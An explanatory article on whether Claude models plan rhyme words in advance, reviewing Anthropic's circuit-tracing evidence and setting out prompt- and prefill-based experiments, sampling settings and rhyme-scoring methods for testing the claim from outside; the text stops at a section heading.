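# Testing from outside whether Claude plans its rhymes: prompt and prefill experiments

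## What Anthropic reported about Claude's rhymes

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a given text. A model writes one token at a time, which is a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as a line break. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

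Rhyming verse is awkward for a language model. The second line of a couplet, a pair of lines whose last words rhyme, has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense, and the earlier words have to lead there. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose a rhyme word first and write towards it.

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company had released in October 2024, often writes towards a rhyme word. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how the model handles a range of short tasks, including writing couplets. They found candidate rhyme words active inside the model before it began the line that would end in one of them.

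### Reading a model's internal activity

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through many layers. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's numbers separately, while attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Anything the model works out at a line break therefore stays available while it writes the next line, so writing one token at a time does not rule out planning.

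The numbers are hard to interpret. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, and researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. They therefore look for features, which are directions in the internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found features by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. They trained it to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from many features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. The version for the poem study has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. People label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is active.

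Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that does roughly what the original does, using parts that a person can name. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The patched replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

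From this patched copy the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to a chosen output token. With attention held fixed, the arithmetic is simple. The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two features on this prompt. The sum of all the arrows entering t is its total input, and t becomes active if that sum passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph to its most influential parts and group similar features by hand.

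Such a graph is a hypothesis about Claude, since two networks can produce the same output in different ways. To test it, the researchers steer Claude itself, turning a feature down or up while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before they measured these effects, which made it harder to fit their interpretation to the results. They also gave most weight to changes in what the model writes, because the method nearly guarantees some of the effects of one feature on another.

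### The carrot and the rabbit

In the main case, the prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at every step, Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the team expected the model to improvise its rhymes, using two parallel paths, one to ensure that the last word made sense and another to ensure that it rhymed. The team had set out to show that the model does not plan, so their finding that it does deserves a little more trust.

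The graph for the word "rabbit" has a different shape, with important parts on the newline, the line-break token between the two lines. The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line, where active features switch on others for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". On the newline, before the second line has any words, those rhyme features activate features for whole words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate a group of features that promote "rabbit" as the next token. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches the vowel and consonant in "grab", so the candidate words match more of "grab it" than its last syllable.

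The two simultaneous candidates are part of the case for calling this a "plan". A network that predicts text might carry traces of likely later words without using them. Lindsey and colleagues argue that Claude does more than this, because it holds several possible endings at once and a nudge towards one of them changes what it writes. The claim about nudging depends on the steering experiments.

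### Changing the planned word

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, Claude ended the line with "habit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which tests for the same behaviour in other models, quotes the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Perrigo's TIME article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, reports that when the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature rather than the word, the line ended in "jaguar". That word makes sense in a line about hunger but does not rhyme with "grab it", so the requirement to rhyme seems at least partly separable from the requirement to make sense.

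The researchers also injected a feature for "green", a word unrelated to the couplet, at the newline. They had found this feature in another poem, where it played the same planning role, and it is active on the word in many contexts, including misspellings. With the feature injected, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Pure improvisation has difficulty explaining this result. If Claude chose its last word by checking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, it should have chosen a rhyming word over "green", unless the injection was strong enough to override the check.

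Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a strong push towards "green" would produce that word wherever it was applied. At one token after another, they turned the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and the "green" feature up, then measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention changed the ending only at the newline. This fits the attribution graph, where the planning features are active only on that token.

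The evidence so far concerns the last word of the line. Maar and colleagues call this forward planning, in which an internal state formed early leads to a particular word or rhyme later. In what they call backward planning, the same state shapes the words in between so that the ending fits. A model could in principle plan forward without planning backward, by storing "rabbit" at the newline, writing the middle of the line without using it, and retrieving it at the end.

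The team looked for backward planning at the word "like", in the middle of Claude's line. They computed a second attribution graph, for "like", and found the same "rabbit" features in it. These promoted a group of features that is active just before comparisons such as "like a", a natural way to begin comparing a hungry man to a rabbit. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this transition to one that suits "habit", since hunger can be called a habit without a comparison. The planned word therefore affected Claude's phrasing several tokens before it appeared.

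Last, the researchers let Claude write the whole second line under each intervention. They estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples per experiment. The construction of the sentence changed along with its ending. The standard error on each probability is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so sampling error is a minor concern. A larger concern is that all 500 lines continue the same couplet.

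### Twenty-five more poems

For a wider check, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, the cases are presumably the 50 pairings of a poem with a word, of which 35 would have worked. If those 50 trials were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%.

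The printed examples are all successes, but they vary in quality. Claude's own continuation of "The silver moon casts its gentle light" ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it had the moon lighting "the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead quite naturally to their new endings. The result was worse in a poem about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word is grammatical but makes little sense.

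One of the "rabbit" examples, from a poem about rain, ends in "hare". Either the team counted near-synonyms as hits or the examples follow a looser standard than the 70% figure does. In both cases, the feature labelled "rabbit" seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself. Planning a meaning is different from planning a rhyme, because "hare" does not rhyme with "grab it" as "rabbit" does.

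The study does not report how often the same poems would end in the target word without steering. This is a small gap, because few second lines about moonlight or rain would end in "rabbit" by accident. A more important omission is how strongly the team steered in the poem experiments. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strength in general as "somewhat ad-hoc". To change an output, they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value rather than just to zero, and they often injected new features well above their usual activity. They also typically tried the intervention at different layers and used the one with the largest effect. They explain that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate. The experiments show what a strong push at a favourable place can do, but it is harder to tell from them how much the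 weaker, natural activity of "rabbit" affects an ordinary run.

Injecting a word tests only whether Claude can use a plan that someone else has supplied, so the 25 poems also can't establish whether Claude had formed a plan of its own.

### How often Claude plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the word Claude was planning, or Claude may not have been planning. Claude could therefore plan in nearly all of its poems or in only about half of them. The study's results do not distinguish between these possibilities, so a test that did not depend on the transcoder would be valuable.

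Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases in which the method worked, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The carrot couplet is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a planning mechanism and uses it on at least some poems. It is weak evidence about whether the model plans any other given poem, and it provides no direct evidence about other Claude models.

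In its summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". This is broader than the claim in the paper, which is that the model "often" activates candidate words before writing the line. The paper's claim is the one the evidence supports, and the one a test should target.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they trace the "rabbit" signal from the newline to the end of the line without explaining why the model retrieved it from there. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder can match a model's activity while computing it differently, for instance by folding a long chain of steps into a single feature. The steering results still support the main claim fairly well, because the team obtained them in Claude itself. The finer steps in the graph, such as the order in which rhyme and word features act, have less support.

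### What people outside Anthropic can do

Maar and colleagues make two fair criticisms of the study: it rests on a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model, and outsiders cannot reproduce it. A researcher repeating the work would need access to Claude's internal activity at every layer, first to train a transcoder and then to steer the model. Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the learned numbers that define the model, so outsiders cannot record or alter that activity.

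Even with access, the cost of computing would be an obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours by their estimate, and the transcoder for Haiku has six times as many features as that. Researchers have used simpler methods to look for the same mechanism in open models, whose weights anyone can download, with mixed results. Maar and colleagues report it in models with as few as one billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the signal at the newline grows with model size, but the larger models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) begin the second line with little planning.

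An outsider can test Claude itself through its programming interface, which lets software send text to the model and receive text back. The interface offers three kinds of control that matter for rhymes. The first is the prompt. An experimenter can change the first line of the couplet, ask for a different rhyme or forbid a word, and compare the lines Claude writes.

An outsider can also sample repeatedly from the model. The interface can draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt yields different lines on different runs, and enough runs give an estimate of how often each ending occurs. Lindsey and colleagues did the same with 500 samples per experiment. An outsider can copy this part of their procedure exactly, but only on an unsteered model.

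The remaining control is prefill, which is text that the experimenter places at the start of the model's answer and the model continues as if it had written it. Lindsey and colleagues mention prefill in a different context, as a way for attackers to write part of a model's answer themselves. In a couplet, an experimenter could begin Claude's second line with "His hunger was a" and count how often Claude ends the line with "habit" rather than "rabbit". Anthropic does not offer prefill on every Claude model, so only some models can be tested this way.

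Prefilling a response is like steering in that both force a change partway through the process, and the model has to continue from there. Steering at the newline changes the supposed plan directly, without touching the text. A prefill changes only the text, so the experimenter has to infer from Claude's next words whether there was a plan for it to disrupt.

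## What planning predicts about the text, and what rival explanations predict

Anthropic's account of the carrot couplet contains several claims, and a line of verse can be evidence for some of them without touching the others. Taken apart, they are:

1. The rhyme influences words that come earlier in the line.
2. Claude settles early on a particular word, or on a few candidates, rather than only on a sound.
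3. The choice sits at the newline.
4. Claude holds the choice in features that represent the word itself.

The text gives evidence only about whether the rhyme influences earlier words and whether a particular word is behind that influence. Claude could write the same second line whether it chose "rabbit" at the newline or one token earlier, on the last word of the first line. The line could also be the same if the network held the plan in a diffuse form, with no feature that a researcher would label "rabbit". Finding out where the plan is and what form it takes requires access to the model's internal activity.

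Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divides the claim differently because the study tests it by steering small open models. Jacopin asks whether an intervention works at only one position, whether that position is the newline, and whether features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. An effect at a single position would not be enough to show planning, because the position might be the one just before the last word, where a push towards "green" makes "green" the next token without any plan. None of these questions is about the middle of the line, where text is most useful as evidence.

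*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives an example of forward planning without backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the next word would probably have been "is" anyway, so the plan to write "Austin" didn't affect it. If Claude planned a rhyme this way, an experiment on text would find that the rhyme had no influence on the earlier words, even though Claude had chosen it in advance. Finding no influence is therefore weaker evidence against planning than finding influence is against improvisation.

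Research inside models can have nearly the opposite problem, because a model may not use information that a researcher can read in it. In *Where's the Plan?*, simple classifiers could read information about the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future tokens are easy to predict although the task needs no plan. If the opening of Claude's line changes because the rhyme changes, Claude has used information about the rhyme, regardless of where that information was stored.

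### Other ways to reach a rhyme

If Claude is purely improvising, the earlier words of a line depend on the subject, the grammar and the rhythm, and changing the required rhyme doesn't affect them. An improviser should also sometimes reach the end of a line where no rhyming word makes sense, so a high rate of sensible rhymes is weak evidence against improvisation. It isn't stronger because an improviser can keep adding words until a rhyme fits, and when the first line ends in a word like "light", some rhyming word nearly always makes sense.

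Claude might also anticipate a rhyme family without choosing a word from it. If the line must rhyme with "light", for example, Claude could steer towards a phrase that "night", "bright" or "sight" could all complete. *Anticipation in LLMs* discusses a related possibility in a poem about an angry turtle by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The poem's first two lines end in "shell" and "tell". According to the post, it seems plausible at first that the model took the possible follow-up "tell" into account when it ended the first line on "shell". A model could also favour "shell" just because it has many rhymes. In the couplet experiments, the experimenter supplies the first line, so the model doesn't choose that line's ending, but it could still leave the choice of rhyme open while writing the second.

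To tell whether Claude plans a particular word or only a rhyme sound, an experimenter has to keep the rhyme the same and make one of the rhyming words unsuitable. The start of the line should change to suit another word if Claude had been writing towards the unsuitable one, but stay much the same if it had only the sound in mind. The carrot couplet suits this test poorly because "grab it" has so few good rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", that knowing the sound is nearly the same as knowing the word. A first line that ends in "light" leaves dozens of words open, so the two explanations' predictions can differ more. They would still differ only in degree, since in Anthropic's own account Claude holds more than one candidate word at once.

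A choice made a few words before the end of the line is harder to distinguish from an early plan. Claude could write "His hunger was like a" before choosing an ending, then settle on "rabbit" and add "starving" to suit it. This would count as planning under the definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* if the chosen word shaped the words before it, because the state only has to come more than one token before the planned word. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the candidates are active before the line begins.

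To end a line with "an owl" rather than "a growl", the model has to choose an article that fits a word it has not yet written. A model that gets this right has looked ahead, but perhaps by only one word, so an effect this late in the line is weak evidence of early planning. The words just after the newline are better evidence, because a late choice cannot have influenced them, but they are also the least informative about how the line will end. A line that begins with "His" can end in almost any word, so an early plan may not visibly affect the text until the third or fourth word. In a short line, a late choice is already possible by then.

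The remaining rival explanation is that the couplet's subject, rather than its rhyme, leads Claude to "rabbit". A reviewer of Lindsey and colleagues' work noted how closely English associates carrots with rabbits, and suggested that "carrot" was probably pushing Claude towards "rabbit" and away from "habit". The reviewer saw this as an influence alongside the rhyme, but a stronger version would compete with planning as an explanation for much of the line. A sentence about someone desperate for a carrot might well mention a rabbit even in prose, and "like a starving" is a natural way to introduce one, so the rhyme could be a coincidence.

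Association cannot easily explain why injecting "green" at the newline changed the whole line, but an outsider cannot run that experiment. An outsider can instead keep "carrot" in the prompt and change the rhyme sound. Association predicts that the line will still lean towards rabbits even when "rabbit" no longer rhymes. Replacing "carrot" with another object would not distinguish planning from association. A planner also needs a word that fits the subject, so both explanations predict fewer mentions of rabbits without "carrot".

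### Two writers with the same output

A small invented example shows how much an experimenter can learn from samples of Claude's lines. Imagine a planner that picks its last word at the newline, "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. It then opens the line with "like a" with probability 0.9 if it has picked "rabbit" and 0.1 if it has picked "habit". Its overall rate of opening with "like a" is

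0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and of the lines that open this way, 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%, end in "rabbit".

Now suppose a writer chooses each word only when it reaches it. It opens with "like a" 58% of the time. It then chooses a last word to suit the opening, ending with "rabbit" 93% of the time after "like a" and 14% of the time after any other opening.

| Line | Planner | Word-by-word writer |
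|---|---|---|
| "like a" … "rabbit" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.58 × 0.93 = 0.54 |
| "like a" … "habit" | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.58 × 0.07 = 0.04 |
| other opening … "rabbit" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.06 |
| other opening … "habit" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.42 × 0.86 = 0.36 |

Apart from rounding, the two writers produce the same lines at the same rates, and a million samples would not tell them apart. Nothing depends on the particular numbers. For any writer,

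P(opening and ending) = P(opening) × P(ending, given the opening)

so a word-by-word writer with the right probabilities can copy any planner's output on a given prompt.

As the example shows, a link between a line's opening and its last word, however strong, does not establish which the writer chose first. In the planner's lines, "like a" goes with "rabbit" and other openings go with "habit" because the planner builds each line for its last word. The word-by-word writer produces exactly the same pattern because it fits the last word to the line.

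Prefill alone does not remove the difficulty. It would distinguish the imaginary planner from the word-by-word writer. If an experimenter forced the opening "like a" after the planner had secretly picked its word, the planner would end in "rabbit" only 60% of the time, against 93% for the word-by-word writer. But Claude does not pick a word at random in this way, because its state at the newline is determined by the text before it, and chance enters only when software picks a token. If Claude has a plan, the 0.6 and 0.4 are more like the strengths of two candidates that it holds at the same time, and the first words of the line shift those strengths. Given the same tokens, the model computes essentially the same probabilities for the next one, whether it wrote those tokens itself or an experimenter supplied them. Prefill does let experimenters test openings that Claude would seldom write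 on its own.

An experimenter can still use text to refute pure improvisation by comparing prompts. For example, the experimenter could replace "grab it" in the first line with "take it", which means nearly the same. The rhyming endings would then be phrases such as "make it" and "fake it", and "like a" doesn't lead comfortably to either. If the planner opens with "like a" only 10% of the time when writing towards these endings, its overall rate falls from 58% to 10%. A pure improviser's rate stays at 58%, because by definition the rhyme doesn't influence its opening words.

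A large fall of this kind would count against improvisation only if the rhyme caused it. "Grab" and "take" differ slightly in meaning, and that difference could also affect the opening. The experimenter can check by asking for a second line that need not rhyme. If the same swap changes the opening just as much, the rhyme did not cause the fall.

The word-by-word writer can also pass this test if it opens with "like a" 58% of the time after "grab it" and 10% after "take it". But then its early words depend on the rhyme, so it is no longer a pure improviser. Claude learned from verse that people wrote, and a poet may well choose a rhyme first and build the line towards it. A model trained on such verse could learn which openings tend to follow which rhymes without ever representing the word at the end.

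No experiment on text can strictly rule out the possibility that the model relies on many separate habits instead of planning. This explanation becomes harder to believe as the prompts become more varied and unusual, because the model would need a great many habits to do what one general method of planning would do. Experiments on text can therefore provide indirect evidence that the model planned a particular word, but direct evidence that it stored the word has to come from inside the model.

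### An argument about testing through an interface

A version of this problem came up in a forum discussion of OpenAI's models. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes models that put almost all their probability on a few answers where many would be acceptable. In a comment made after ChatGPT's release at the end of that month, the writer gwern gave its verse as another example. gwern observed that ChatGPT's poems were nearly always rhyming quatrains with regular lines, and that it was difficult to get it to write anything else.

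Gwern did not think that ChatGPT understood rhyme in general, because it failed on new puns and unfamiliar rhymes and seemed to rely on memorised word pairs. With those pairs, however, it rhymed too reliably to be finding each word at the last moment. Gwern suspected that the model planned its lines, and that further training on human ratings had made it plan more than the base model, which had learned only to predict text.

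Another commenter guessed that the amount of planning had stayed about the same. On this view, the base model already looks ahead and finds some plausible continuations, but it makes the first word of each only slightly more likely, because most text continues in other ways. Training on ratings then teaches the model to rely much more on the continuations it finds. The commenter thought the general idea was specific enough to test directly, and liked that the test would need only access to the models' interface.

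Gwern replied that better planning might be hard to tell from outside. A tuned model could rhyme more often because it plans its rhymes better, or, with no better planning, because it has stopped doing the other things base models do after a line of verse, such as ending the poem, adding a comment or starting a new poem. Gwern also expected the probabilities to mislead, since a tuned model might consider several rhymes internally and put nearly all its weight on the safest. Gwern thought half-written lines were an uncertain test too, because they put the model in a position it would not normally reach, and recommended the comparison as a goal for interpretability research, the study of models' internal workings.

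The objection is sound, but it concerns whether one model plans more than another. Under both of the commenters' explanations, the models look ahead to some extent, whereas a test of Claude against pure improvisation checks whether the rhyme affects the early words at all. Gwern's point matters when an experimenter compares several Claude models. If a newer one shows a larger effect, it may plan more, or it may stick more closely to the task.

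A web search in December 2026 found no published test of Claude's rhymes that used prompts or prefills, though it may have missed one. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the steering-location experiment from end to end.

### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to the carrot prompt would distinguish between most of the explanations. The experimenter can replace "grab it" with "take it", keep "grab it" but rule out "rabbit" as an ending, or keep the first line and ask for a second line that does not have to rhyme. Results from ruling out "rabbit" are the hardest to interpret, because naming the word in the instruction may itself lead Claude to mention rabbits.

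The table's predictions assume that only one explanation is true. If several are true together, the results would fall somewhere between their predictions. A writer that had learned suitable openings for every rhyme, without storing any word, would match every prediction for a planned word, so the table has no separate row for it.

| Explanation | Change the rhyme, keep the carrot | Keep the rhyme, rule out "rabbit" | Ask for a line that need not rhyme |
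|---|---|---|---|
| Pure improvisation | Only the last word changes | Only the last word changes | "Rabbit" becomes rarer |
| Rhyme family without a chosen word | The opening changes to suit the new sound | The opening stays nearly the same | "Rabbit" becomes rarer |
| Choice a few words before the end | The opening stays the same and the last few words change | The opening stays the same and the last few words change | "Rabbit" becomes rarer |
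| Association by meaning | The opening still suits "rabbit" | The opening still suits "rabbit" | "Rabbit" stays about as common |
| Word planned before the line | The opening changes to suit a new word | The opening changes to suit another word, such as "habit" | "Rabbit" becomes rarer |

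## Choosing a Claude model, sampling from it and scoring its rhymes

Anthropic's claim concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, which most people can no longer use. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company retired it on 19 February 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. It was due to stay available until 19 June 2026 on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, and until 5 July on Google Cloud, according to Google's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

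The companies set those dates in advance, and the removals could have been delayed. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a later list, does not include Claude 3.5 Haiku among the models due for removal or those already removed. Either way, both companies had already closed the model to new customers.

Researchers can now use the model only by requesting continued access through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point, so someone may still run the test on the right model.

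Everyone else has to use a later Claude, and a result on a later Claude does not test the claim about 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's recommended replacement, Claude Haiku 4.5, has its own weights, so 3.5 Haiku could have planned its rhymes even if Haiku 4.5 improvised every one. Evidence that Haiku 4.5 plans would make the original finding a little more plausible, but it would mainly be a discovery about Haiku 4.5.

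### Which models accept prefill

A request to Claude contains a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. To prefill an answer, the experimenter ends the list with an unfinished assistant message, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. The prefill cannot end in a space, so "His hunger was a" has to end with the letter "a". Claude may then extend that letter into "an" or "almost" instead of starting a new word, so a scoring program should check that the continuation begins with a space.

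Models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error if given a prefilled answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. It does not discuss using prefill to test for planned rhymes.

As of early December 2026, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 accept prefill on Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. It promised to keep Haiku 4.5 only until 15 October 2026, so it could now retire that model at 60 days' notice. Existing Bedrock customers can also use Sonnet 4.5 until 8 April 2027, though AWS may cut off accounts that leave it idle for 15 days. Anyone who wants to run a prefill experiment should do so soon and save every raw answer, because others may not be able to repeat it.

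For newer models, Anthropic suggests moving the partial text into the user's message, noting that the previous response broke off there, and asking Claude to continue. This probably works well for a summary or a piece of code, but it changes a test of planning, because the half-line is no longer the start of Claude's own reply. Claude may correct it, comment on it or start the line again. If Claude rewrites the opening, the experimenter no longer controls the words that the test was meant to hold constant.

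Even when Claude continues the line as asked, the quoted version gives it more opportunity to plan. After a prefill, the next word follows the half-line directly, as it would if Claude had written the whole line itself. In the quoted version, other tokens come in between, including the closing quotation mark, the rest of the instruction and the marker that opens Claude's answer. Claude has already read the half-line by then, and can use its computation at each of these tokens to look for an ending. A good rhyme could therefore come from a plan that Claude formed after reading the half-line, so it wouldn't be evidence that Claude had a plan at the newline.

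Newer models still accept assistant messages earlier in the conversation. An experimenter could put the half-line in one and ask Claude to continue. The half-line would at least be labelled as Claude's own text, but the extra tokens would remain. Experiments that change only the prompt avoid this problem and can run on both older and newer models.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking. This is a serious problem for a test of hidden planning. A model asked to rhyme with "light" could list "night", "bright" and "sight" in its reasoning, choose one, and then write a line that leads to it. The line would look planned, but the plan would be in text the model could read back, whereas Anthropic's claim is about a plan that exists only in the model's internal activity.

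The experimenter could not reliably separate the two by reading the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* guide, the interface never returns the raw text, but at most a summary written by a different model. That summary may well leave out a list of rhymes.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suit the test because they reason only on request, and prefill works only without extended thinking. On several later models, the experimenter can switch reasoning off. On Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models, reasoning is always available, and the model controls how much it uses. These models sometimes answer easy requests directly, and Anthropic now reports reasoning token counts, so an experimenter could keep only the answers that used no reasoning tokens. But this would select the samples in which the couplet was easy for Claude, which may be those in which it least needed a plan.

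The table gives the position on Anthropic's own interface. "Effort" is a setting for how much work Claude puts into a response.

| Model | Prefill | Temperature | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes, on older interface versions | Yes, by default |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes, on older interface versions | Yes, by default |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | No | Default only | Yes, by default |
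| Sonnet 5 | No | Default only | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | No | Default only | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5, all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | No | Default only | No |

Haiku 4.5 is the best choice for most of the experiments because it accepts prefill, does not reason unless asked, and has no retirement date yet. Opus 4.5 can serve as a second model until it is retired.

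### Temperature and token probabilities

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "rabbit" has probability 0.6 and "habit" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature close to 0, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for the carrot couplet.

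The default temperature is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and is the right setting for estimating how often each ending occurs. Losing control of temperature therefore matters fairly little. On newer models, the experimenter can't use near-zero temperature, a cheap way to get Claude's preferred line for each of several hundred couplets. Haiku 4.5 still allows it, but only with an interface version older than the one Anthropic released on 21 October 2026, which removed the setting for every model.

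Default sampling excludes the rarest tokens. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default for a related setting, top_p, from 0.999 to 0.99. The software now draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. A word with a 0.5% chance of ending a line may therefore never appear, however many lines the experimenter collects.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 among the models whose text carries a watermark. Raschka, who writes and teaches about language models, explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens influence the random choice of the next token. Two runs of the same prompt begin with the same preceding tokens, so their lines may resemble each other more than independent draws would. Anthropic has not yet published enough detail to tell how large this effect is. An experimenter can count exact duplicates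 as a rough check and use many different couplets to reduce the risk.

Some companies' interfaces return the probability of each token along with the text, so one request ending in "His hunger was like a starving" would give the chance that "rabbit" comes next. Anthropic's release notes don't seem to mention adding this feature to Claude's interface. Without it, the experimenter has to sample the ending repeatedly. If a word has a 1% chance of appearing, 100 samples will miss it about 37% of the time.

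The lack of probabilities from the interface matters less for longer stretches of text. The chance that a whole line ends in "rabbit" is a sum over every possible way of writing the middle, so an experimenter would estimate it by sampling lines even if the interface returned probabilities. Anthropic offers a batch service for large sets of requests at half the normal price.

### Why the couplets have to be new

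The carrot couplet is a bad choice for testing later Claude models, even though it is the obvious one to try. Anthropic published it in March 2025, and articles and papers have quoted it since. It cannot have been in Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data, because Google Cloud lists that model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and Opus 4.5 a month later, so the couplet could have been in the training data for both.

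A memorised couplet looks just like a planned one. If Claude remembers "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the opening will suit the ending because an earlier model wrote it that way. Changing the instructions, for example by forbidding "rabbit", may not rule out memorisation. Claude might then write a line about "a powerful habit", which would appear to show it adapting its plan, but it could have memorised that line too, because papers have quoted it.

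Other examples from Anthropic's study, including the one about the silver moon, carry the same risk. An experimenter should write new first lines, search the web to check that nobody has used them, and keep them private until the experiment is over. The experimenter can also give Claude the first half of a line and ask for the rest. If Claude returns the exact wording, the line was either in its training data or too predictable to be much use.

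New first lines can still end in words with overused rhymes. Many poems rhyme "heart" with "apart", and a model could have learned that pair without any general ability to plan. The set should therefore mix common rhyme words with less common ones. Each first line should also end in a single stressed word, since rhymes for phrases like "grab it" are hard to score.

### Deciding what counts as a rhyme

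A program can do most of the scoring. It removes punctuation and anything Claude has added after the second line, then looks up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary. The usual choice for English is the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a free list from Carnegie Mellon University that gives American pronunciations for more than 130,000 words and marks which vowels carry stress.

Two words form a perfect rhyme if they have the same sounds from the last stressed vowel to the end, and different consonants just before that vowel. "Light" is L-AY-T in the dictionary's notation and "night" is N-AY-T, so they match from AY onwards. In a vowel-only rhyme, such as "light" and "time", the stressed vowel matches but the consonants after it do not.

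For a first line that ends in "light", the scoring might look like this:

| Last word of Claude's line | Sounds from the last stressed vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| night | AY-T | Perfect rhyme |
| appetite | AY-T, with weaker stress | Perfect rhyme, if weaker stress counts |
| delight | AY-T, with the same L before it | Identical sound, counted separately |
| time | AY-M | Vowel-only rhyme |
| late | EY-T | No rhyme |
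| light | AY-T | Repeated word, not a hit |

Perfect rhyme is the better main measure because it is less likely to happen by chance. Vowel-only rhymes are worth counting separately because they are common in song lyrics and Claude may use them on purpose. Repeated words need their own rule because a simple program will count "light" and "light" as a rhyme, although repeating a word takes no rhyming skill.

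A last-word rule would fail on the carrot couplet because the program would compare "rabbit" with "it", find different stressed vowels and report that Claude had missed the rhyme. Words with two pronunciations, such as "wind" and "tear", are a smaller problem. The simplest solution is to accept a rhyme if any listed pronunciation fits, as long as the program does the same in every condition.

No dictionary has every name, compound or invented word. A program that treats a missing word as a failure will undercount rhymes, especially where Claude uses more unusual words. This could make two conditions appear to differ when they don't. The experimenter should list the missing words, have someone score them by ear without knowing which condition they came from, and report how many there were. The same person should check a random sample of the automatic scores, since a scoring error reversed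 a result in work on open models.

### How often a line would rhyme by chance

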